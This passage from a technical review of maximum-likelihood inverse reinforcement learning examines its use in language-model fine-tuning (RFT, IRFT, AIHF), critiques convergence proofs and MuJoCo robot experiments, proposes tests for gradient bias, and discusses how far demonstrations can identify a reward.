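*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li et al., 2024) applies this form of ML-IRL to demonstrations. The usual method for such data is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the demonstrated responses. The paper's first algorithm, Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT), trains a reward model and a policy in $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner samples responses from its current policy and takes $K$ reward steps, each comparing a demonstrated response with a sampled one. It then updates the policy to the optimum for the new reward.

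Here the reward gets $K$ steps per policy update, the reverse of the arrangement in which the policy gets several updates per reward step. $K$ is large because generating text is slow. The convergence proof assumes that each policy update is exact. Even so, the gradient is biased after the first reward step of each round, because the samples come from a policy that was optimal for an older reward.

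With a step size of order $1/\sqrt{TK}$, the theorem bounds the smallest expected squared gradient of the run by

$$O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{TK}}+\frac1T\Big).$$

The second term comes from the stale samples. If the $K$ steps of a round point in random directions, the squared distance they cover is of order $K/(TK)=1/T$. If they all point in the same direction, it is of order $K/T$. A bound of order $1/T$ is therefore plausible only when $T$ is at least comparable to $K$. Li and colleagues state their overall rate for $T>K$, but conclude that a large $K$ is not harmful. Their RFT experiments used $T=1$, and in that case the bound does not shrink however long the reward is trained.

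The proof also assumes that response probabilities have a positive lower limit $\pi_{\min}$, and its smoothness constant grows as $1/\pi_{\min}^2$. With $10^{511}$ possible responses, that factor exceeds $10^{1020}$. Assuming a smooth reward instead gives a much better constant. If $\nabla r$ changes by at most $L_g$ per unit of $\theta$, differentiating the likelihood twice shows that its curvature is at most

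$$\frac{2L_g}{\beta}+\frac{L_r^2}{\beta^2}.$$

With an unrestricted reward, ML-IRL and SFT have the same best policy, because any policy $\pi$ that gives positive probability to the same responses as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Limiting the reward can make them differ. Li and colleagues give an example with three responses, a uniform reference and one demonstrated response. SFT puts all the probability on that response, while ML-IRL with rewards between 0 and $R$ gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, or 58 percent at $R=\beta$. The difference shrinks to zero as $R$ grows. Any advantage over SFT has to come from such limits, from the training procedure or from additional data.

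The second algorithm, IRFT, replaces the reward model with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Each step raises the log-probability of a demonstrated response and lowers that of a sampled one. If the samples come from the current policy, the second part averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, and the expected update is the same as SFT's. Stale samples, which come from an earlier policy, push the model away from that policy. The practical version also passes the reward difference between the two responses through a log-sigmoid function, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. Stale samples are thus arguably part of why IRFT works, and not just a source of error.

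The results don't show a consistent benefit from refreshing the samples more often. With $T=1$, IRFT is the same as an earlier method called self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), and two rounds correspond to a second SPIN iteration. The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, grouped by total training:

| Passes over the data | Rounds $T$ | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters |
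|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| 2 | 1 (SPIN) | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| 4 | 2 (SPIN) | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| 4 | 10 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

After SFT, the Pythia average was 37.27. On the larger model, the best IRFT run scored 0.01 points higher than SPIN with the same amount of training.

RFT beat SFT on average score and win rate in a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model evaluated the outputs, but it had also selected the 10,000 training responses.

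### Adding people's preferences

The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with supervised fine-tuning, fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of responses, and then optimizes the policy for that reward. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) merges these stages into one bilevel problem called AIHF. Its outer objective is the likelihood of the preferences plus a weight $w$ times the likelihood of the demonstrations.

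At each step, the learner improves its policy with a reinforcement-learning routine such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). It then draws a demonstration $\tau^E$, a response $\tau^A$ from its own policy, and a pair in which people preferred $\tau^W$ to $\tau^L$. Writing $R$ for the total reward of a response and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the reward gradient is

$$g=w\big[\nabla R(\tau^E)-\nabla R(\tau^A)\big]+\big(1-\sigma(R(\tau^W)-R(\tau^L))\big)\big[\nabla R(\tau^W)-\nabla R(\tau^L)\big].$$

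The preference part doesn't involve the policy, so an unfinished policy biases only the first part.

Merging the stages can help. For example, suppose two responses are equally good, 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, and six of ten comparisons favour the first. At $\beta=1$, RLHF gives the first response a probability of 0.6, because it adjusts the SFT policy using a reward fitted only to the ten comparisons. The joint method pools the counts and gives $56/110\approx0.51$.

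The convergence theorem has the same rates and assumptions as the 2022 result for ML-IRL. One of these assumptions, ergodicity, cannot hold for text generation, because a growing text never returns to an earlier state. The argument that matches two agents step by step would not need this assumption. The theorem also has no term for the evaluation error that PPO leaves.

The smoothness proof also makes a smaller error by bounding changes in the preference gradient using $L_g$ alone. That bound implies the gradient is constant when the reward is linear, but the sigmoid weight still changes with $\theta$. Adding $L_r^2/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the smoothness constant fixes this without changing the rate.

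In the experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preferences, AIHF scored 1.17 on a separate reward model, against 0.71 for RLHF and 0.63 for SPIN. With 10,000 preferences, AIHF scored 1.19 and RLHF scored 0.90.

Li and colleagues could not fit PPO for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on their hardware, so they used online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of its own responses ranked by the learned reward. The leaderboard average rose from 59.46 to 64.75, compared with 63.19 for ordinary DPO on the preference data. Two joint methods without a separate reward model reached 64.29 and 64.50, so most of the gain over ordinary DPO seems to come from combining the data. The explicit reward model had 72.6 percent accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks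 the better response higher, compared with 71.2 percent for one fitted to preferences alone.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 models are long out of date, and their scores are useful mainly for comparing methods. Later work has kept looking for ways to avoid preference data. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) argues that RLHF's several stages and kinds of data make training difficult and costly, and *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) also uses only demonstrations. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) covers the wider field and stresses the need to build neural reward models from human data.

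*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) learns a more interpretable reward from a small set of features of the whole response. A simple classifier separates demonstrations from the policy's own samples, and its output serves as the reward. The paper reports improvements with and without a preceding SFT stage. The classifier's objective differs from that of ML-IRL, so ML-IRL's convergence theorems do not automatically apply to this method.

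*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that alternates between two optimizations, each run to completion. The first fits a reward that separates demonstrations from the model's own responses, using a log-sigmoid loss, and the second optimizes the policy for that reward. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. With SPIN, the score reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29.

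Two rounds are too few to show convergence, and fully optimizing both the reward and the policy in each round can be unstable. With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, the log-sigmoid loss gives $r=\log(\pi^E/\pi_t)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\pi_t$ is the current policy. The next policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi^E/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is less than 1, each round overshoots by more than the last.

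Suppose there are two responses, the expert chooses the first 60 percent of the time, the reference model chooses it half the time, and $\beta=0.1$. Starting from the reference model, the policy chooses the first response 98 percent of the time after one round and almost never after two. Even if the process settled, it would do so at 59 percent instead of 60, because the log-sigmoid loss has a different solution from the likelihood. Real training probably avoids the worst of this by stopping well short of either optimum.

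Small gradient steps on the likelihood avoid this problem. If the reward's only parameter is the advantage of the first response over the second, the curvature of the likelihood in this example is at most $0.25/\beta^2=25$. With exact policy updates, any constant step size below 0.08 therefore converges to the reward that gives the first response a probability of 60 percent. The curvature still requires the reward to move slowly, even though the policy never lags behind it.

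## What the robot-control experiments show

The main experimental evidence for single-loop ML-IRL comes from simulated robots. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested their algorithm on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots have one leg (Hopper), two legs (Half-Cheetah and Walker), four legs (Ant) or a human shape (Humanoid), and all must move forward. The score is the total true reward that the learned policy collects in an episode.

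### The algorithm as tested

At each reward step, the learner, which uses soft actor-critic, does the following:

1. It loads the policy network and Q-network from the previous reward step.
2. It trains both for 10 episodes under the current reward.
3. It samples five trajectories from the new policy and five from the expert data.
4. It updates the reward network once, using the difference between the two sets of reward gradients.

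Each network has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and is trained with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent. The learning rate is 0.003 for the policy and Q-networks and 0.0001 for the reward network.

| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy update | One soft policy iteration | 10 episodes of soft actor-critic |
| Q-function | Exact | Neural network trained on samples |
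| Reward step | Gradient times a constant step size | Adam |
| Trajectories per gradient | One infinitely long pair | Five finite pairs |
| States and actions | Finite sets | Continuous |

The first difference matters most. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the policy can train for 10,000 simulator steps between reward updates, and soft actor-critic usually takes about one gradient step per simulator step. This procedure is closer to a nested loop that stops early than to the theorem's single update. The extra training should reduce the gradient bias, so good results here can't show that one policy update per reward step is enough.

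The runs also included few reward updates. Zeng and colleagues recorded scores after 1 million simulator steps on Hopper and 2 million on the other tasks. With full-length episodes, that allows only about 100 reward updates on Hopper and 200 on the others, though early falls would have shortened some episodes and allowed more.

Adam divides each component of the reward gradient by a running estimate of that component's size, so each reward weight typically moves by at most about 0.0001 per update. The reward therefore changes slowly, which helps the policy track it. Near a solution, however, Adam scales up small gradients, along with any noise and bias in them, whereas the theorem's steps shrink with the gradient.

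### Imitation from one demonstration

Zeng and colleagues compared two versions of ML-IRL, one whose reward depends only on the state and one whose reward also depends on the action. There were four main baselines:

- f-IRL fits a state-only reward by matching the expert's state visits.
- GAIL trains a policy to fool a classifier that tries to tell its behaviour from the expert's.
- AIRL sets up a similar contest but builds the classifier so that it yields a reward.
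- IQ-Learn learns only a soft Q-function and works out the reward from the soft Bellman equation.

The table gives average scores over six random seeds, with a single expert trajectory as data:

| Task | ML-IRL, state-only | ML-IRL, state-action | f-IRL | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,090 ± 18 | 3,122 ± 287 | 3,075 ± 237 | 2,816 ± 204 | 2,981 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,473 ± 167 | 4,087 ± 195 | 4,376 ± 230 | 3,302 ± 244 | 4,176 | 5,098 |
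| Walker | 4,380 ± 394 | 4,505 ± 121 | 4,464 ± 332 | 1,113 ± 144 | 3,961 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 4,675 ± 26 | 4,984 ± 178 | 4,572 ± 170 | 1,154 ± 422 | 4,363 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,390 ± 162 | 5,241 ± 72 | 5,244 ± 164 | 3,016 ± 714 | 5,227 | 5,351 |

AIRL is missing because it performed poorly even after a lot of tuning. The IQ-Learn scores for Ant and Humanoid come from the original IQ-Learn paper, because Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce them. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions, scored 760 on Ant and below 100 on the other tasks.

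ML-IRL clearly beats f-IRL only on Ant, where its state-action version leads by 413 points, more than the two spreads combined. On Half-Cheetah, the same version trails f-IRL by 289 points, more than either spread but less than their sum. If the spreads are standard deviations, the Half-Cheetah gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and one such result among ten comparisons could well be due to chance. Each of the other eight differences is smaller than the larger of its two spreads.

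The choice of reward inputs matters at least as much as the choice between these two algorithms. The state-only version scores 386 points higher than the state-action version on Half-Cheetah and 309 points lower on Ant, and both gaps exceed the combined spreads.

The Humanoid scores overstate how well the policies perform. In the standard version of the task, the robot earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, or 5,000 in a full episode. A policy that balanced without going anywhere would therefore score close to the expert's 5,351.

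Using ten demonstration trajectories instead of one made little difference to ML-IRL. Only the state-action version on Half-Cheetah clearly improved, from 4,087 to 4,417. On Walker, the same version fell from 4,505 to 4,114, with a spread of 733. GAIL improved far more, from 1,154 to 4,234 on Ant. Much of ML-IRL's advantage over GAIL therefore comes from needing less data.

Even with ten trajectories, ML-IRL fell as much as 25 percent short of the expert, so a shortage of demonstrations doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Short training, network error and gradient bias are all possible causes, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

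The journal version repeats the comparison with five demonstrations and five seeds, but reports no spreads. Some scores differ a lot from the 2022 results for the same number of demonstrations. State-action ML-IRL rose from 4,338 ± 107 to 4,846 on Half-Cheetah, and f-IRL rose from 4,682 ± 222 to 5,124 on Ant. State-only ML-IRL beat f-IRL on four of the five tasks in the 2022 comparison with one demonstration, but lost to it on four of five in the journal version. The safest conclusion is that ML-IRL and f-IRL imitate about equally well.

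Zeng and colleagues cite these experiments as strong evidence that the algorithm works well with neural networks, even though its convergence bound grows with the number of states and actions. The scores support that claim, but they don't test the bound, because the tested algorithm does far more policy training than the theorem assumes.

### Transfer to a disabled robot

Transfer tests the reward better than imitation does. Zeng and colleagues used demonstrations from an intact ant and tested transfer to an ant with two disabled legs. In the reward-transfer test, each method learned a reward on the intact ant, and soft actor-critic then trained the disabled ant on that reward. In the data-transfer test, each method ran IRL directly on the disabled ant, using the intact ant's demonstrations.

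| Test | ML-IRL, state-only | f-IRL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward transfer | 188 | 156 | 130 | −1 | 320 |
| Data transfer | 222 | 189 | −5 | −12 | 320 |

A state-only reward suits this test because it is less likely to work only under the original dynamics. Adding $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ to a reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only under the original dynamics, because the expected value depends on them.

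In the two-state example, adding the term with $\Phi=1$ in state 1 and $\Phi=0$ in state 0 to the true reward, $\theta=1$, produces a penalty of 0.9 for "go" and a reward of 2 in state 1. The agent still chooses "go" with probability 0.547. If "go" starts to fail half the time, the agent would choose it with probability 0.528 under the true reward but 0.436 under the altered one. A state-only reward cannot penalize "go" without penalizing "stay" equally, so the only ambiguity left in this example is a constant added to the reward in every state.

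State-only rewards also let the learner use demonstrations that record states but not actions. However, they cannot represent preferences about actions, such as the penalty for large joint forces in the true reward of these robot tasks.

IQ-Learn probably fails because it computes its reward from a Q-function that depends on the intact ant's dynamics, a dependence that state-only rewards reduce. Errors in the Q-function also carry over into the reward.

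Training with ML-IRL's transferred reward achieves 59 percent of the score achieved with the true reward, so the transferred reward captures something useful about the task. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of robots, the table gives no measure of spread, and the journal version repeats its numbers. The transfer test also leaves out state-action ML-IRL, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the algorithm and how much from the state-only reward.

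### Later comparisons

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) later partly confirmed the imitation results in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. They reran ML-IRL on the same five tasks, with one demonstration and five runs per method, and it reached 87 to 101 percent of the expert's score. The single-loop algorithm also beat the baselines on most tasks in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, which used three seeds.

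When Chen and colleagues reran f-IRL, it scored below 1,000 on every task, including 362 on Hopper, where the 2022 paper reported 3,075. There was probably a problem with the rerun, because Chen and colleagues argue that a basic form of f-IRL follows the same gradient as state-only ML-IRL, up to a constant factor. Their proof overlooks variation between trajectories, so the match is not exact, but both gradients are zero when the learner's state visits match the expert's. The demonstrations may also differ. Chen and colleagues report using the same ones, but their Half-Cheetah expert scores 12,266, compared with 5,098 in the 2022 paper.

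ML-IRL did much worse on harder tasks. When an ant had to find its way through a maze, ML-IRL scored 4.2 in the easiest maze, where the expert scored 35.6, and 0.3 in the largest, where the expert scored 11.5. When a robot hand had to turn a pen, ML-IRL scored −251 and the expert scored 1,063.

The new method in that paper, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), beat ML-IRL on all of these tasks. PIRO penalizes large changes in the reward, but under the published settings this penalty should have no effect. It measures how far the reward has moved since the current round of policy training began, and PIRO took only one reward step per round, so the reward had not yet moved when the penalty was applied. It is therefore doubtful that PIRO's results show that a slower-changing reward helps the policy keep up. Other differences, such as PIRO's larger reward network, may explain its higher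 scores.

PIRO's theory has a related problem. Chen and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls if each reward maximizes an estimated gain minus $C\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in any reward value. But the estimated gain is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and $C$ is always larger than $2/(1-\gamma)^2$. The best choice is therefore never to change the reward, so the algorithm satisfies the guarantee but learns nothing. The earlier KL argument suggests a fix, since a penalty of $\epsilon^2/(2(1-\gamma)^3)$ is enough. This penalty is much smaller than the gain when $\epsilon$ is small, so the reward can improve.

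Other papers improve the policy learner. *IL-SOAR* (2025) adds exploration to ML-IRL by training four critics, and reports consistent gains on four tasks. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) uses expert data to help the policy learn within a fixed 5,000 training steps per iteration. It reached 70 percent of expert performance about twice as fast as a maximum-entropy IRL baseline on Half-Cheetah and 18 times as fast on Hopper. These results suggest that policy learning is a bottleneck. They don't measure the gradient bias, since a better policy learner would raise the score even if every reward gradient were exact.

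*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closer to testing the effect of the number of policy updates. AIRL with soft actor-critic and several policy updates per reward step learned faster than AIRL with proximal policy optimization, and came close to expert performance. However, the comparison changes the policy algorithm as well as the number of updates. AIRL failed in the 2022 experiments, but those used a single demonstration trajectory, while the demonstration buffer here held up to a million steps.

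### An experiment that would measure the bias

Imitation scores are a poor guide to gradient bias. In the two-state example, a cold-started learner matched the expert's policy exactly even though its learned reward was almost 80 percent too low. The robot-control experiments also use only one run length per task, so they can't show how fast the gradient shrinks as runs get longer.

A direct test would vary the number of policy-training episodes per reward update, for example 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, and keep everything else fixed. It would compare the settings both after the same number of reward updates and after the same number of simulator steps, because more policy training per update means fewer reward updates in the same number of steps. Repeating the runs with the policy reset before every reward update would show how much the warm start contributes.

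To measure the bias at any point in a run, the experimenter would save the reward and the policy, freeze the reward, and train a copy of the policy until it stops improving. The bias is the difference between the average reward gradients of the saved policy and the trained copy. The expert's trajectories cancel out of this difference, so they add no noise.

Sampling noise would make the squared length of this difference too large on average. To avoid this, the experimenter can split the trajectories into two independent halves, compute the difference in each half, and take the inner product:

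$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle\hat b^{(1)},\hat b^{(2)}\rangle\big]=\|b\|^2.$$

Halving the reward's learning rate would help identify the source of the bias. If soft actor-critic tracks the reward like warm-started soft value iteration, the bias should roughly halve at a similar stage of training. If it behaves like soft policy iteration near the optimum, the bias should fall to about a quarter. If the bias barely changes, the critic's evaluation error is the more likely cause.

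A test of the convergence rate would need plain gradient steps instead of Adam and several run lengths $K$ fixed in advance, such as 100, 400 and 1,600 reward updates, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. The fully trained policies would also provide estimates of the true gradient. Each fourfold increase in $K$ halves the theorem's leading term, so the average squared gradient should eventually fall at least that fast. If it levelled off instead, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would have failed, most likely exact policy evaluation.

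These measurements would require 50 additional full training runs per setting, for ten checkpoints in each of five seeds. The reference policies would also be imperfect, since soft actor-critic may stop improving before it reaches the optimum. It would make sense to try the test first on a small problem with a finite number of states, where the experimenter can compute the optimal policy and the bias exactly.

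## Telling the remaining bias from other causes of a wrong reward

A lagging policy is one of several reasons a learned reward can look wrong. The estimated likelihood gradient is the most useful quantity for telling these reasons apart. With a linear reward, this gradient is the feature gap, which is the expert's discounted feature totals minus the learner's.

| Possible cause | What shrinks it | Test, and the result that points to this cause |
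|---|---|---|
| Lagging policy | More policy updates or smaller reward steps | Freeze the reward and keep training the policy: the gap moves |
| Evaluation error | A more accurate critic | Compare the critic with long simulations: it misjudges differences between actions |
| Sampling noise | Larger batches | Use ten times as many trajectories per step: the reward fluctuates about a third as much |
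| Too few demonstrations | More demonstrations | Fit the reward to random halves of the data: the two rewards disagree |
| Reward class too narrow | More features or looser limits | Enlarge the class: the likelihood of held-out demonstrations rises |
| Expert does not follow the softmax model | A better model of the expert | Predict the expert's choices in a second environment: the predictions fail |
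| Data cannot distinguish the rewards | A second environment or outside knowledge | Start from different rewards: the final rewards differ but the policies agree |

It makes sense to test the algorithm first, since this requires no new data and an unfinished policy can distort the other tests.

### Testing the algorithm

A feature gap can be interpreted only after its noise has been measured. In the two-state example, the number of discounted visits to state 1 has a standard deviation of 0.57 across expert trajectories. With five trajectories from each of two policies, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.37, so a real difference of 0.195 would be indistinguishable from noise. About 70 trajectories from each policy are needed before a difference of that size equals two standard errors.

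Sampling noise also causes errors in the reward. With a reward step of 0.1, one pair of trajectories per step and an optimal policy throughout, $\theta$ fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Using ten pairs per step reduces this to 0.075.

The two tests for lag are the ones proposed for the robot experiments. The first freezes the reward while the policy finishes training. If the gap changes by more than its noise, the policy was lagging behind the reward. The second repeats the run with half the reward step size. The two runs need to be compared at the same reward, because after the same number of steps the slower run's reward has changed less.

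Both tests can mislead if the policy optimizer stalls. With the earlier critic, which misjudges "go" and "stay" by 0.05 in opposite directions, the reward settles at $\theta\approx0.83$ and the observed gap is zero. Neither test changes anything, so a reader could wrongly blame the reward class.

In a large problem, the best check is to train a second policy from scratch on the frozen reward, with a larger critic or a different algorithm. If the new policy collects more reward plus entropy than the original, the original optimizer had stalled. Simulating many trajectories from a few states, starting with each action in turn, also checks the critic directly. Only the critic's errors in the differences between action values matter.

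You can also test the algorithm on a version of the problem small enough to solve exactly. To do this, you can choose a reward, generate demonstrations from its softmax policy, and run the algorithm with exact Q-values and expected gradients. If it can't recover a reward that fits the demonstrations, the problem is in the code or the step size. If it can, you can add back sampled gradients, the neural critic and the finite dataset one at a time. Passing this test doesn't rule out lag or evaluation error in the full problem, where a longer horizon can make both much larger.

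### A lagging policy and a capped reward

Suppose two learners both end up choosing "go" half the time in the two-state example. The expert chooses it with probability 0.547, so both learners have a feature gap of 0.195.

The first learner's policy lags behind its reward. It updates the reward with Adam, and $\theta$ rises by 0.034 per step. Adam's steps stay nearly constant in size when the gradient keeps its sign. The policy makes the partial updates of Cen and colleagues with $c=0.1$, and it still chooses "go" only half the time as $\theta$ passes 1. The second learner trains its policy fully, but its reward class caps $\theta$ at $\log2\approx0.693$. At that reward, the optimal policy is exactly uniform.

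| | Lagging policy | Capped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward $\theta$ | 1 | 0.693 |
| Observed feature gap | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Gap after 10 more policy updates, reward frozen | 0.066 | 0.195 |
| Gap after 50 more policy updates, reward frozen | 0.001 | 0.195 |
| Gap at the same reward with half the reward step | 0.095 | 0.195 |
| Gap after raising the cap to 2 and refitting | Not applicable | 0 |

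The lagging learner had the correct reward when it stopped. If it had continued, the false gap would have pushed $\theta$ above 1. The capped learner's reward is 31 percent too low, and more policy training cannot correct it.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Zeng and colleagues bound the likelihood error from a finite dataset by $\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2|\mathcal{D}|)}$, which is about 1.36 for $C_r=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 trajectories. They double it to bound the likelihood lost by maximizing $\hat L$ instead of $L$, which gives 2.72. Lowering the doubled bound to 0.1 would take about 74,000 trajectories. Extra policy training or a smaller reward step would not lower it.

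In the two-state example, a learner that chose uniformly at random would lose only 0.03 in likelihood, so a guarantee of 2.72 doesn't rule out even that learner.

The doubling argument also has a gap. It applies the bound to the fitted reward, which depends on the data, but the bound holds only for a reward chosen in advance. This gap is easy to fix for linear rewards. If there are $d$ features between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights sum to at most 1, replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2d/\delta)$ makes the bound hold for all weights at once. With 1,000 features, this increases 1.36 to 2.30.

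The actual error is usually much smaller. In the two-state example, 100 expert trajectories determine the visit count with a standard error of 0.057, and therefore $\theta$ with a standard error of about 0.1. In a real problem, one can estimate the standard error by resampling the trajectories and refitting the reward. But resampling can't reveal errors that all the demonstrations share. If they all come from one driver on weekday mornings, random halves of the data will give similar rewards no matter how unusual that driver is.

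Too few demonstrations can also leave a feature gap that never closes. Under any policy, the discounted visits to a state equal the starts there plus $\gamma$ times the expected arrivals. When transitions are random, a finite sample usually violates this equality slightly. If the reward has a separate weight for every state–action pair, no policy can then match the sample exactly, and $\hat L$ has no maximum. Part of the reward drifts at a steady speed without affecting the policy. More demonstrations slow the drift, and a small penalty on the weights stops it.

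### Why a zero gradient does not certify the reward

Even with unlimited demonstrations and an optimal policy, a zero gradient shows only that the learner's feature totals match the expert's. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that produces a given policy. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives each action a positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state. At temperature 1, the reward

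$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

makes $\pi$ optimal and $v$ its soft value function. No other rewards do so. Since $v$ is arbitrary, there is one free number per state. For a road network with 300,000 states and three actions in each, the reward has 900,000 values, and the policy determines only 600,000 of them.

In the two-state example, setting $v=0$ gives a reward of $-0.79$ for "stay", $-0.60$ for "go" and 0 in state 1. This reward fits the expert perfectly, although it gives nothing for reaching state 1. It is the logarithm of the expert's policy, so it predicts the same behaviour whatever the transitions. If "go" began to fail half the time, the real expert would choose it with probability 0.528, but this reward would still predict 0.547.

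The ambiguity does no harm in the original environment, because all rewards compatible with a softmax expert rank policies there in the same order, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This guarantee no longer holds if the transition probabilities change even slightly. For rewards that may depend on the next state, the compatible set then always includes rewards at the maximum distance from each other, as measured in the new environment. The same happens if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect transitions.

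A slight change can do so much damage because the free part of the reward can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a fitted reward equals the true one plus a penalty of 900 for "go", a bonus of 1,000 in state 1 and nothing for "stay". At $\gamma=0.9$ the additions cancel exactly, and the agent behaves as before. If "go" then fails 1 percent of the time, the agent loses an extra 9 units on average each time it chooses "go", so it almost never chooses it. Limits or penalties on the size of the reward reduce this danger, but they don't identify the true reward.

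Gradient ascent doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Adding $v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so with exact gradients and a separate weight for each state–action pair, gradient ascent never changes the part of the initial reward that lies along these directions. Runs from different starting points can therefore produce different rewards but the same policy.

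When the true reward is known, as in a small test problem, comparing the numbers directly would count this harmless difference as an error. A better comparison first removes it. Skalse and Abate choose a fixed policy, compute its ordinary value function under each reward, and replace each reward by

$$r(s,a)-V^\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')].$$

This is the advantage of action $a$, the amount by which it beats the policy's average. For a uniform policy in the two-state example, the true reward and the logarithm of the expert's policy both give advantages of $-0.31$ for "stay" and $0.31$ for "go".

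Their STARC metrics then divide by the size of the result before measuring the distance. A small STARC distance guarantees that a policy optimized for one reward loses little under the other. Errors of scale don't change the distance, however, so the cold-started learner that settled at $\theta\approx0.21$ would be at distance zero from the true reward. Scale affects a softmax agent's behaviour, so for ML-IRL the advantages are worth comparing before dividing by their size.

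### Finding out more about the reward

Observing the expert in a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that the expert's behavior in two environments with the same reward but sufficiently different transitions or discount factors determines the reward up to a constant. For the two-state expert, it would be enough to observe one environment where "go" always works and another where it fails half the time. This can take a lot of data, since distinguishing 0.547 from 0.528 by two standard errors takes about 5,600 choices in each environment. Cao and colleagues suggest checking how sensitive the underlying linear equations are to small errors before relying on them.

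Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also work. Call two states linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. When transitions are deterministic, the reward is then unique up to a constant if a chain of links connects every pair of states. This condition fails for a robot that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at each step, because it always alternates between black and white. Adding $c$ to the reward of every black square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every white one leaves its behaviour unchanged. If the robot could also stay where it is, the condition would hold.

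There may be no state-only reward that explains the expert's policy. Cao and colleagues derive a system of linear equations that can test this, because it has a solution exactly when such a reward exists. With many actions, there are more equations than unknowns. If the least-squares solution leaves a larger residual than error in the estimated policy can explain, the reward needs to depend on actions.

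For other reward classes, one can compare the held-out likelihood of the fully trained policy with that of a flexible policy fitted directly to the demonstrations. If the trained policy's likelihood is clearly lower, this suggests that the reward class is too narrow, which Renard and colleagues measure as realizability error. The gap can be small even when the reward is far off. In state 0, the capped learner loses only 0.004 in log-likelihood per choice, which would take several hundred choices to detect.

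### When the expert does not follow the softmax model

A good fit in one environment is weak evidence that the expert follows the softmax model. With an unrestricted state–action reward, the model can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability, even if the expert chooses in a completely different way.

For example, suppose an expert takes the action with the higher expected discounted reward 95 percent of the time, regardless of how much higher it is. In the two-state example, this expert chooses "go" with probability 0.95 for every positive $\theta$. ML-IRL fits $\theta\approx6.27$ whether the true value is 0.1 or 100, and the feature gap is zero. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that one can learn from such a policy which action is best but not by how much. The paper also extends its identifiability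 result to experts who use other strongly convex regularizers instead of entropy, although the recovered reward depends on which regularizer the analyst assumes.

A second environment where "go" fails half the time can expose the problem. This expert still chooses "go" there with probability 0.95, while the fitted model predicts 0.87. About a hundred choices would probably be enough to detect the difference.

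Some violations are harder to detect. Suppose the expert uses a softmax over ordinary Q-values, which ignore future entropy. At a true $\theta$ of 1, this expert chooses "go" with probability 0.616, and ML-IRL fits $\theta\approx1.48$. When "go" fails half the time, the fitted model predicts a probability of 0.571, and the expert's actual probability is 0.577. This prediction is off by only 0.006 even though the fitted reward is almost 50 percent too high.

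People depart from the standard model in other ways. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically and often care about risk, whereas most IRL methods assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), analyses how far an expert may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

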